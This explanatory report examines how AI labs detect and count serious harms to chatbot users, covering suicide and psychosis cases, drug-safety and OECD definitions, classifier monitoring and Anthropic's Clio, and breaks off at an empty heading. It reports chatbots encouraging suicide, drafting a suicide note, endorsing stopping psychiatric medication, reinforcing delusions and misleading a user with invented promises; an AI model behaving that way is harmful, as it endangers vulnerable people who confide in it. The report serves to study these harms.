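# How AI labs detect and disclose serious harms to individual users

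## What counts as serious harm to a user, and who can see it

Hundreds of millions of people use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Character.AI. The companies that develop the underlying models and offer them to the public are known as labs. Some users come to serious harm during or after a period of use. They die, nearly die, enter hospital, suffer a lasting disability, or lose something comparable, such as a job or a family. It is often unclear whether the chatbot had any part in the harm, because the conversations are stored in the user's account and on the lab's servers, while relatives, doctors and officials know what happened to the person. Drug makers and regulators have long dealt with a similar problem through pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm after they go on sale. Chatbots have no monitoring system as well established or as extensive.

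Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in early February 2025. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and attributed this to job hunting. She first used the word "depression" at Thanksgiving, by which time she was living with them. Her father is a psychologist who studies depression. Her parents found her a therapist and sought medical help for her physical complaints. Neither they, the therapist, nor her best friend knew she was suicidal, but she had told ChatGPT, which she had set up to answer as a therapist called Harry.

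Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, spent months looking for an explanation in her daughter's phone, outgoing mail, voice memos and journals. She said in The Times' *My daughter used ChatGPT as a therapist, then took her own life* (2025) that she had not thought of ChatGPT. In July her daughter's best friend asked to see the laptop and found the ChatGPT log, which was nearly 1,800 pages long. Much of it is mundane, such as recipes, cover letters and names for a puppy. It also contains months of questions about sleep, psychiatric drugs and doses, and a plain statement from the daughter that she was having suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT responded to that statement by praising her courage and giving her a long list of steps, including finding a therapist and calling 988, the US crisis line. It later wrote the note she left for her parents.

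OpenAI, the lab behind ChatGPT, had every word of the conversations on its systems. NPR does not report whether any employee or automated check flagged them at the time. OpenAI presumably could not see the death, because it would have seen only that an account had stopped being used, which also happens when people lose interest. The parents saw slow mornings and could tell that their daughter had been on her phone for a while. Her therapist heard only what she chose to bring up in sessions.

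Public authorities have a limited view of these harms. The CDC, the US national public health agency, publishes the country's main record of violent deaths, which draws on death certificates and on reports from coroners, medical examiners and police. A chat log gets into those files only if somebody finds it and hands it over, and in Ithaca nobody found it for five months. Even an official who has read the messages may not know what to do with them. The Guardian (2026) reported that Christopher Wilkinson, the coroner at a British inquest, had read the messages that the person who died sent to ChatGPT. He said he was concerned about the effect of AI software but felt unable to act, given its growing scope.

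### The kinds of harm

Suicide is only one of the harms at issue. *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) is an early attempt to list them ("iatrogenic" means caused by treatment). Frances, a psychiatrist, and Ramos, a student, searched journals and news coverage from November 2024 to July 2025. They are openly hostile to the labs and call their own evidence anecdotal, but the report is still useful as a catalogue of what can go wrong.

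Serious harms to users include suicide and self-harm, delusions and mania, and dangerous medical advice. In a lawsuit, a Florida mother holds Character.AI responsible for the death of her teenage son. A man with no history of mental illness came to believe that he was living in a simulated reality, and he cut contact with friends and family to a minimum because a chatbot had told him to. Dangerous medical advice overlaps with delusions and mania. For example, a woman with severe mental illness became convinced after using ChatGPT that her diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop her medication.

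In sexual exploitation of minors, the harm can lie in the conversation itself. Frances and Ramos cite a federal lawsuit over an 11-year-old girl's exposure to explicit content on Character.AI. They also cite role-play bots on the platform that people had built to groom users who said they were underage. A user's own crisis can also lead to violence. A 35-year-old man with severe mental illness became convinced that somebody had "killed" his chatbot companion. He attacked his mother when she tried to intervene, and police shot him.

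Harmful dependence is the vaguest category. Frances and Ramos thought it was too early to estimate its extent, and a person who talks to a chatbot for hours a day and slowly drops their friends may never have anything that looks like a crisis. The categories also overlap. The man who attacked his mother was attached to a chatbot, deluded and violent, so different people might count him as one case or three.

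### Sign, reply, event, cause

Like much of the public discussion, the same list fails to separate bad chatbot replies from events in real people's lives. Alongside real deaths, it includes a stress test in which a psychiatrist posed as a desperate 14-year-old boy and several of ten chatbots urged him to kill himself. The result is alarming, but no real boy was involved. A bad reply is different from a warning sign in a conversation, an adverse event in someone's life, or a harm that the chatbot helped to cause.

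An invented user, Dana, illustrates the differences between a warning sign, a bad reply and an adverse event. She is 41 and takes medication for bipolar disorder. Several nights in a row, she tells a chatbot at four in the morning that she has hardly slept, has never felt better and is about to put her savings into a business. Her messages are a warning sign because they suggest she is at risk, though nothing has happened to her so far. She asks whether she still needs her tablets, and the model replies that she knows her own body best and that stopping sounds reasonable. That reply would be bad even if a tester had typed the question. Eleven days later, her sister drives her to hospital, where doctors admit her with mania. The admission is an adverse event, meaning a harm that follows use of a product, whether or not the product caused it.

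Nothing so far settles whether the chatbot helped cause the harm. If Dana stopped taking her tablets the morning after the reply, there is a fairly strong case that the reply contributed. If she had stopped a week before she asked, the reply cannot have led her to stop, though it may have kept her from starting again. She may also have ignored the reply.

Each of these things can occur without the others. Dana could have typed the same messages, slept for twelve hours and been fine. The model could have urged her to ring her psychiatrist that day, and she could still have ended up in hospital. Or she could have asked only for help with a business plan and been admitted with no visible warning. The lab has the messages and the reply, the hospital has the record of her admission, and perhaps only the sister knows when Dana stopped taking her tablets. Nobody can judge the cause without combining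 this evidence.

In Rottenberg's case, the warning signs are plain and the death is certain, but the chatbot's replies were mixed. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, thought the chatbot had responded to what Rottenberg asked for and not necessarily to her state of mind. Rottenberg's mother, Reiley, is more careful about cause than many headlines. Chatterjee (2026), in *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis*, reports that Reiley does not believe ChatGPT caused the death. She thinks that without it, more of her daughter's distress would have spilled over to the people around her, "and she might be alive today". On this view, ChatGPT may have contributed to the death even if all its replies were sensible.

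The same distinctions apply in the lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. The suit alleges that ChatGPT coached him. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI answered in court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that, by his own account, he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Neither side disputes that he died or, by OpenAI's own account, that there were warning signs. They disagree about the chatbot's replies and the cause of his death. That many prompts to seek help are evidence of good replies, but also evidence that his messages gave cause for concern just as often.

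Treating warning signs as events is probably the most common mistake. In *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an analysis of state laws, the Future of Privacy Forum says it knows of no scalable and highly accurate way to predict an individual's intent to self-harm outside strict clinical settings. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent therefore measures warning signs in conversations, and nobody can convert it into a number of attempts or deaths.

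### Two ready-made definitions

Drug regulators ran into the same muddle long ago and fixed the vocabulary. Their international standards body, the ICH, set out the terms in a guideline that Europe adopted as European Medicines Agency's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995). An adverse event is any untoward medical occurrence in a patient who has received the product, with no need for a causal link. It becomes an adverse reaction when a causal link is at least a reasonable possibility. Either one is serious if it

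- results in death;
- is life-threatening;
- requires admission to hospital, or prolongs a stay;
- results in persistent or significant disability or incapacity; or
- is a birth defect.

Doctors may also use their judgement to count other important medical events as serious, if the event might jeopardise the patient or might need treatment to prevent one of the outcomes above. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), the current guideline for medicines already on sale, keeps the same criteria. Both guidelines give developing a dependency as an example of such an event, which is relevant to chatbots.

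In drug-safety rules, whether an event is "serious" depends on its outcome or on what somebody had to do about it. This differs from severity, which is intensity; a severe headache, for example, is usually of minor medical importance. The rules also favour including reports first and sorting them later. When a patient or doctor reports an event unprompted, the company must treat it as a suspected reaction even if the reporter has given no view on the cause.

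The most widely discussed definitions for AI come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to a person's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human or other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. The definition of an AI hazard replaces "leads to" with "could plausibly lead to". An incident is serious if, for example, someone dies or suffers serious harm to their health. Harm to health includes mental harm, and use includes uses the developer never intended.

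The two schemes differ most on causation. An adverse event only has to happen after someone takes the medicine, whereas an AI incident has to be caused by the AI system, directly or indirectly. If chatbots were medicines, Rottenberg's death would count as a serious adverse event as soon as anyone reported it. Under the OECD definition, someone must first decide whether ChatGPT led to her death, at least indirectly, and her own mother hesitates over that. An organisation that records only cases that meet the OECD definition will record many late and some never. Legal definitions of a reportable incident must also either require causation or leave it out.

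### Three hard cases

If a man in crisis gets a reply that encourages him, but his flatmate happens to come home early and sits up with him until morning, that is a near miss. The medical criteria fit such cases poorly. "Life-threatening" covers only a patient who was at risk of death at the time, and excludes an event that might have killed him had it been more severe. Doctors could disagree about whether it still counts as an important medical event. Drug rules include a category for medication errors that someone catches before they reach a patient, but whether a company must report them varies by region.

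The OECD scheme is better here because Perset and Aranda explicitly class near misses as hazards. The AI system has to be what could plausibly lead to harm, so a user's distress alone is not a hazard. But almost any poor reply to a distressed person meets that test, and so many people use chatbots that a register of hazards could fill up with millions of entries that nobody reads.

Dana's case is a relapse in someone who was already ill. It is easy to classify under the drug criteria, because she went into hospital, which makes the event serious, and reviewers weigh her history when they look at other possible causes. Her history makes the case harder to classify under the OECD definition, because bipolar disorder does relapse by itself, and anyone who wants to exclude the case can say so. But people who are already ill may be the ones a chatbot is most likely to hurt, and a rule that put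 every relapse down to the illness would leave their relapses uncounted.

Divorce is the hardest of the three to classify. FlowingData's *Falling out of love with a chatbot* (2025) summarises New York Times reporting on Ayrin, a woman who fell in love with a ChatGPT persona. She later lost interest in it, developed feelings for a new friend who also had an AI partner, and told her husband that she wanted a divorce. A husband in that position might well blame the chatbot. The drug criteria don't cover divorce because it is not a medical occurrence. The OECD definition covers it only if it harmed someone's mental health, and that person might be the husband, who was not the user. It is not obvious that Ayrin was harmed, as she may be happier. The loss of a family belongs among serious harms because it can wreck a life, but an outsider can't tell from a divorce alone whether it did.

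### Why the definition comes first

Choices like these determine what the figures look like, as two existing counts show. For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers in Quebec collected 71 news articles about 36 cases of psychiatric crisis after chatbot use. Of the 61 articles they could code fully, 35 concerned a death by suicide and 12 a psychiatric admission. The evidence was mostly chat logs or screenshots, and one of the 61 articles drew on police or medical documents.

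A Danish team, Olsen and colleagues, instead searched the case notes of a psychiatric service. According to a summary by the computer scientist Reiter in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, they found 38 cases in which chatbot use had done harm, for example by reinforcing delusions or mania. That was fewer than 0.1% of the service's patients.

News coverage suggests that the main danger is suicide, especially among the young, while the Danish psychiatric notes point to psychosis. Both impressions depend partly on how the cases are found. Journalists write about deaths, and about families who have found a log and are willing to share it. Psychiatrists record what patients tell them, so a patient like Rottenberg, whose therapist did not know about the chatbot, would not appear in the notes as a chatbot case. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) explain in *Towards a common reporting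 framework for AI incidents* that the OECD's incident monitor finds its cases in news media, so it shares the journalists' bias. They plan to open it to direct submissions.

The medical criteria also miss some harms. A case in which a bot grooms a child may not involve death, hospital admission or disability, so it would count only if a doctor judged it important. The mother whose son attacked her was not the person using the product, so her injuries are not an adverse event in the drug sense, though the OECD definition would cover them if the chatbot led to the attack. A good deal of distress also falls below every threshold for serious harm, though it can be severe. NPR's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes a woman who was told by ChatGPT when and where on the Californian coast she would meet her soulmate. When she scouted the spot and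 could not find the promised bench, ChatGPT moved the meeting to another beach.

A lab's count is also biased if it includes only what the lab can find in its own logs. Counting warning signs mostly finds people who put their distress into words. If the lab counts bad replies instead, it finds the model's failures but misses harm that comes from months of unobjectionable replies, which is the harm Reiley describes. No single definition avoids these biases, so a lab that publishes a figure needs to state what it counted.

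### How a lab can learn of harm

The 2025 drug guideline lists sources of reports that apply fairly well to chatbots too. Patients, relatives, friends, lawyers and clinicians all submit reports. Drug companies also find cases in scientific literature, studies, regulators' databases, the press and lawsuits against them. They must regularly screen any website or app they run for signs of adverse events.

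For a lab, the product is such a platform. Its own conversations are the nearest source, and automated classifiers, programs that sort messages into categories, can flag some of them. Users can complain, and families or clinicians can write in if they know where. Police and coroners may ask for records. There are also outside collections, such as the Human Line Project and the AI Incident Database, but Reiter points out that most people have never heard of them. Rottenberg's case reached the AI Incident Database through press coverage, and OpenAI commented on it to NPR in response to a reporter.

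An AI lab has a complete record of what a user read in a chat but no record of what happened to them afterward. To learn the outcome, it depends on someone outside the company who knows the chat history exists. A drug company, by contrast, typically hears about the outcome first and then has to reconstruct what the patient took, when and how much.

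## Finding signs of danger in conversations

Users of a popular chatbot write far more than a lab's staff could read, so software screens their messages first and people see only what it flags. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in late April, describes this process for ChatGPT. It mostly covers users who might attack other people, and its description is an awkward fit for users who are themselves in danger.

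### From written rule to decision

Detection starts with a taxonomy, a written list that defines each category to look for. The public part of OpenAI's is its usage policies, which prohibit threats, harassment, terrorism and weapons development, among other things. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) also mentions the promotion of suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. OpenAI may also search for categories it has not made public. A woman who is suing the company over death threats from a ChatGPT user alleges in her *Complaint* (2026) that it has a "Mass Casualty Weapons" classifier it has never disclosed. A lab could sensibly build such a classifier for something that has never happened, so its existence would not be strong evidence that the problem is widespread, though she treats it as such.

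Next comes the automated scan. OpenAI names four kinds of tool, among others:

- A blocklist is a list of forbidden items, such as words or links.
- Hash matching turns a file into a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known files.
- A classifier typically gives each message a score for each category, such as 80% for self-harm.
- A reasoning model, which is a language model that works through a problem before it answers, can read a conversation against the written rule and take the context into account.

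Blocklists and hash matching are fast, predictable and cheap to run, but they find only what somebody has already listed. They are useful against child sexual abuse images because many of these circulate for years. OpenAI uses blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, along with a classifier from Thorn, an American nonprofit. Lists are much less useful for detecting despair. Any sensible keyword list would miss the messages that Dana, the invented user with bipolar disorder, wrote about her sleepless nights and her savings, and a list that included "suicide" would flag sociology students writing essays on Durkheim's *Suicide*. Classifiers and reasoning models can do better because they respond to meaning, but they cost more to run and their mistakes are harder to predict.

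When the software flags a conversation or an account, trained reviewers look at the flagged passage, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI says the reviewers work in secure systems with limited access to user information. They can find that the user broke the rules or may commit violence, pass the case on for closer study, or dismiss it. If they find a serious breach, OpenAI aims to ban the user immediately from all their accounts, and the user can appeal. The most serious cases go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and OpenAI may then notify the police.

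This process would probably not help Dana. She threatens nobody and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who looked only for violations and violence would have to dismiss her case. OpenAI deals with distress mainly through the chatbot's replies. It trains ChatGPT to calm the situation and show local crisis lines, and since 2025 it has used a router that can pass the sensitive parts of a conversation to a different model. For teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's, human reviewers also help decide whether to alert the parent. OpenAI does not say what a reviewer should do about an adult who is a danger only to herself.

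Anthropic, which makes Claude, has described a broadly similar arrangement. According to *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), it trains its models to refuse harmful requests and runs classifiers that detect and block harmful conversations. A small number of authorised staff may read flagged conversations. Google, Meta, Character.AI and xAI have their own products and policies, so neither description necessarily applies to them.

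### When to act, and on how much evidence

Some checks run during a conversation. OpenAI's classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time, so the company can block an image or switch to another model before the next reply. Checks this fast must use little compute and can draw only on the conversation so far. Later analysis can use slower models and weeks of history, but it can come too late, since a person in crisis may act within hours.

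The lab also has to choose a threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a message. A low threshold catches more people in danger, but it also sends reviewers many more harmless conversations. Reviewers can keep up if the threshold is high, but they miss people who understate the danger they are in. Because few conversations involve a crisis, even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms.

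Labs can set different thresholds for different responses. A low score can justify showing a crisis line, since it is only a small nuisance to someone who doesn't need it. Having a stranger read the conversation is more intrusive and should require stronger evidence, and sending police to someone's home should require stronger evidence still. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* reports that OpenAI acknowledged dangerous gaps in 2025, in which "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing".

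Tamkin and colleagues provide rare evidence of both false alarms and missed warning signs. They had a Claude model score a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they seemed, grouped the conversations by topic, and compared the scores with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged each group. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often flagged requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs contain many personal details. They also flagged questions about computer security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. The classifiers flagged only 31% of one group of role-play conversations on sensitive themes, which the Claude model had found concerning.

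That comparison used another model's judgment as the standard, so a gap between the two measures shows that two automated judges disagreed. On the role-play, it is hard to say which was right. The false alarms are more convincing, because a reader can tell without expertise that a monster's hit points are harmless.

### Risk that builds over weeks

The sequence of Dana's messages should worry a reader, as should how far it departs from the way Dana usually writes. Each message is unremarkable on its own. Plenty of people sleep badly or have an idea for a business, and many patients have good reasons to ask whether they still need their tablets. A classifier that scores each message separately could therefore correctly give every one a low score.

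The simplest remedy is to count an account's flags and look for a rise. This works when individual messages are alarming enough to be flagged. It would not help Dana, because none of Dana's messages would be flagged.

A lab can instead give a model the whole conversation and have it assess the person rather than the latest sentence. This takes more computation if the model rereads a long text, and a shorter summary may omit the important detail. It also misses anyone who opens a new chat every night. To detect these users, the lab has to link conversations across the account, which comes close to keeping a running assessment of the user's state of mind.

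Labs already do this kind of linking for a different purpose. In October 2025 OpenAI reported on its work against scammers, hackers and covert propaganda. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* quotes the company as focusing on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". This approach is harder to apply to a woman becoming manic, because she has no scheme for investigators to identify and they have no reason to close her account, as they would a propaganda network's.

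In its April 2026 account, OpenAI accepts that a message can look harmless on its own but worrying as part of a pattern, within one conversation or across several. OpenAI says ChatGPT is now better at recognising such patterns in long, high-stakes conversations, but the account includes no figures for how many cases the improved system catches or misses.

### The flags in Raine v. OpenAI

The most detailed public claims about what a lab's monitoring detected in one user's messages come from the lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old Californian. In their *First Amended Complaint*, his family allege that OpenAI's moderation software analysed every message and image he sent between September 2024 and his death on 11 April 2025. They say it flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. They also say that flagged messages rose from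 two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

If the numbers are right, the threshold can't explain what happened. Raising it from 50% to 90% would have cut the number of flagged messages by almost nine-tenths, but 23 would have remained, all from one boy. A simple count of flags would have shown the weekly rise. By the family's account, the software worked well enough for much of that time, but no person or system acted on the results.

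However, Raine's family say that a photograph he sent on the day he died, which bore directly on his plans, scored 0% for self-harm. They also cite OpenAI's documentation, which puts the software's accuracy at up to 99.8%. Both figures can be correct, because high average accuracy on a test set doesn't guarantee an accurate score for a particular image. Somebody who had read the preceding weeks of conversation would have understood the photograph immediately.

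The complaint also includes cruder counts. Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. A chatbot also mentions suicide when it offers a suicide crisis line, so ChatGPT's total mixes attempts to help Raine with the replies his family object to. The counts show how much of the conversation was about suicide, but they are poor evidence of whether the replies were good.

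The significance of the scores depends on when they were made. The family allege that OpenAI's systems tracked the crisis as it unfolded. If OpenAI stored the scores at the time, it had the warning on its servers while he was alive. But OpenAI also offers its moderation software to outside developers, and anyone with a chat log can run it through such a tool afterwards. Scores made that way would show only what the software could have detected, which is a weaker point. OpenAI's internal records could show when the scores were made.

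The family also argue that OpenAI could have intervened, since ChatGPT readily refuses to reproduce a copyrighted book. The comparison is fair in that it shows ChatGPT can refuse a request. It is less clear that ending the chat would have helped, because a boy cut off in the middle of a crisis may be left to face it alone. The family say OpenAI could also have sent the conversation to a human reviewer, which seems the stronger suggestion.

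Long conversations may have weakened the replies as well as the monitoring. Raine's family cites test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5, a later model. By the family's reading, GPT-4o, the model Raine used, had a perfect score on self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but scored 73.5% when the test ran over several turns. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows.

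OpenAI denies responsibility. In its court filing, it called the death a tragedy and said that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it, Bloomberg Law reported. It also argued that Raine had broken the terms of use and deliberately worked around the safety features, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the family quoted his chats selectively. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and in December the family chose to keep only part of them sealed. OpenAI could accept all 377 flags and still make these arguments, and the family could be right that nobody responded even if the chatbot did not cause the death.

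No trial has tested the numbers. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases against OpenAI, including this one, be coordinated (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By August, the court had got as far as approving the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

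### Clio, or reading without readers

A classifier finds only the kinds of trouble that somebody has thought to define. Anthropic built Clio to look for the rest, without having its staff read the conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) gives the system a new name, Anthropic Insights, but the method is much the same as the one Tamkin and colleagues described:

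1. Claude reads each conversation in a large sample and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted done. Its instructions are to leave out private details.
2. Another program turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A standard method called k-means then sorts the answers into groups. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
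3. Claude looks at examples from each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
4. The system arranges thousands of small groups under broader headings.
5. Analysts explore the result on a kind of map, where they can colour the groups by language, say, or by how often Claude refused to help.

The system has two privacy safeguards besides the instructions to Claude. It drops any group with too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the finished descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

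Clio seems to work well on broad subjects. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. An audit of a run on 5,000 real conversations found no private data in the final descriptions. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, about a twentieth of a cent each, so cost is a weak reason for a lab not to examine its conversations.

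Clio is poorly suited to finding one person in danger. If Dana's chat landed in the sample, Claude might summarise it as a question about psychiatric medication, and Clio would group it with thousands of ordinary questions about side effects. If the analysts asked specifically about signs of mania, the group might be too small for the system to keep. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is no use for finding rare patterns, cannot prove that a behaviour is absent, and covers only the conversation, not what happens afterwards. Each research study also draws its own random sample from a fixed period, so it can't follow one user from week to week.

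Clio can also overstate problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one, however trivial. The group descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the instructions slightly favour titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Anthropic advises allowing an answer such as "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select the conversations first. These mistakes are hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations behind the groups. In work with outside researchers in 2026, Anthropic discarded all the answers to one question because it strongly suspected that bad wording had made them misleading. Anyone using a headline figure for "distressed users" produced this way should check how the question was worded.

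For safety work, Anthropic runs Clio with some of its privacy protections turned off. It keeps small groups, skips the final privacy check and can trace results back to individual accounts, though only a few authorised staff may see them. This version is more likely to find someone like Dana. But the cases Tamkin and colleagues describe involve spam, automated sexual role-play and people reselling access to Claude. In each case, staff investigated the accounts before removing them, and Anthropic said it took no automatic action based on the groupings alone.

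### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, as Sophie Rottenberg did, and some presumably do so because no person is listening. If they learn that a stranger may read their messages, they may stop confiding, which would deprive them of an outlet and the lab of a warning sign. Shelby Rowe, a suicide prevention expert, told reporters that human moderation would raise privacy concerns, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death*. She also doubted that AI understands distress well enough to recognise it and respond properly, which makes it hard to leave moderation entirely to software.

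False alarms strengthen the objection, because if most flagged users are in no danger, most of the private conversations that reviewers open belong to people who did not need review. A system that can identify suicidal users can also identify users of a particular religion or political party if its instructions are changed. Tamkin and colleagues list harm to civil liberties among the risks of tools like Clio.

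The labs mostly address privacy concerns by limiting who can see what. OpenAI points to its confidentiality rules and notes that parents cannot read a teenager's chats, even when it alerts them. When Anthropic uses Clio for research, staff see only descriptions of large groups of conversations. *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that employees cannot access raw conversations and that Clio never analyses a specific individual. But this is true only of the research use. Clio's safety runs can be traced to individual accounts, and a user who had read only that document might well feel misled. Anthropic did publish the difference, but in a technical paper that few users will open.

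The strength of the research protections is also in dispute. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered medical details from up to 65% of the artificial chats they targeted in a local copy of Clio. Anthropic acknowledges the risk but thinks the reward would not come close to justifying such an attack on the real system.

A firmer privacy guarantee is possible in principle. *Urania* (2025) describes a similar summarising system built on differential privacy, which limits mathematically how much the presence of any one record can change the probability of any given output. Here a record is a single conversation, but someone who has confided in a chatbot every night for a year has hundreds of them. Extending the guarantee to everything one user has written remains an open problem. The summaries are also somewhat worse than those made without the guarantee.

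Better mathematical privacy guarantees would not solve this problem, because a guarantee that hides every individual's identity also prevents a lab from finding the person who needs help. To reach a user, the lab has to identify her account, which requires either her consent or a good argument for acting without it. The strongest argument is probably that the lab already stores her messages and scans them for other purposes, such as stopping spam. It would then be awkward for the lab to cite her privacy as the reason for not noticing that she is ill.

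### Conversations outside the scan

Even a perfect monitor would cover only part of what people say to AI models. Anthropic's research studies exclude business customers. Its safety runs cover some of the traffic through its programming interface, which lets other companies' software use Claude, but they exclude certain accounts, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. Under these agreements, the lab does not keep the conversations. A company may want this to protect its trade secrets or patients' records. But employees also talk to workplace chatbots about personal matters such as divorce, and the lab cannot analyse those conversations after the chatbot has replied.

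Products built on a lab's programming interface split the evidence of danger between two companies. Suppose a small firm sells a companion app that runs on a large lab's model. The firm knows who the customer is, perhaps how old she is, and how many hours a day she spends on the app. The lab receives a stream of requests from the firm and may have no way to tell which of them come from the same person. It could scan each request for alarming content, but it would struggle to spot a change in one user over several weeks. The firm could spot that change if it has built monitoring.

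When a lab releases an open-weight model, it publishes the trained parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. The lab cannot scan these conversations for signs of danger because they stay on the machine running the model or with the company hosting it. The lab can train the model before release to respond well to a person in crisis, but others can retrain it afterwards.

People also use more than one chatbot. Dana might discuss her business plan with one and her tablets with another, and neither lab would see both conversations.

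## Estimating how many users are affected

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the percentages of ChatGPT users who show signs of a mental health crisis or of unusual attachment to the chatbot. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted these percentages to numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

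| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages | Claimed fall in undesired replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 65% |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (broader definition) | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | about 80% |

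Some users show more than one kind of sign, so adding up the rows would count them more than once, and OpenAI does not say how many there are. The total could be anywhere from 1.2 million people a week, if the categories overlap as much as possible, to just under 3 million, if they don't overlap at all. News reports have also merged the categories. Arise News' *OpenAI Reveals 0.07% of ChatGPT Users Show Signs Of Psychosis* included suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%, although OpenAI counts them separately and found explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent about twice as often.

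OpenAI's share of users and share of messages for suicide can't be meaningfully compared, because the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. For psychosis and mania, both shares use the same definition, and the share of messages is about one-seventh of the share of users. If the average user sends 35 messages a week, a user with these signs sends about five messages that show them. Because OpenAI rounds its figures, the real number could be anywhere from two to eight, but even eight messages would give a classifier little evidence.

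### Better replies, by OpenAI's standard

The last column measures the chatbot's behaviour, not whether fewer users were in distress. OpenAI compared how often its updated GPT-5 model and the version released on 15 August gave replies that did not fully comply with the company's own written rules. It did not publish the starting rate, so a 65% fall could mean a drop from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

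OpenAI also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to grade more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. They found that the newer model gave 39% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. These reductions are smaller than the headline ones, but the tests differ because OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases for this one.

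The clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77% of the time, but two people answering at random would often agree too. If clinicians reject half of all replies, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and their actual rate is about midway between that and perfect agreement. If they approve of four replies in five, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and 71% is barely better. These figures cover only judgments about replies. The 0.07% depends on judging whether a user shows signs of psychosis, and OpenAI published no figure for how often clinicians agree on that.

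### No second set of figures

Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish updated data within six months to a year. By early October 2026, a little over eleven months later, OpenAI did not appear to have done so. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than one billion. With one billion users, the old percentages would mean 700,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million in each of the other groups. These numbers are only a guess, because the percentages come from an earlier user base and an earlier model.

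Most of the work published since then looks at how models reply to users. MentalHealthBench tests how well models respond in realistic conversations. Transluce, an AI research organisation, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model versions from various labs. In August 2026 it reported that newer models do much better when the crisis is obvious, but still sometimes struggle with role-play or creative writing about suicide. Neither project measures how many people are in crisis.

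OpenAI's first report on teenage users came out in October 2026. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day and that under 2% use the chatbot for more than three hours straight. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of Reuters' coverage, adds that nearly half of the teenagers who were shown a reminder to take a break paused or stopped within five minutes. The summary mentions no estimate of how many were in distress, and this can't be worked out from time spent, because a teenager in distress may have only a short conversation.

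### The arithmetic of rare events

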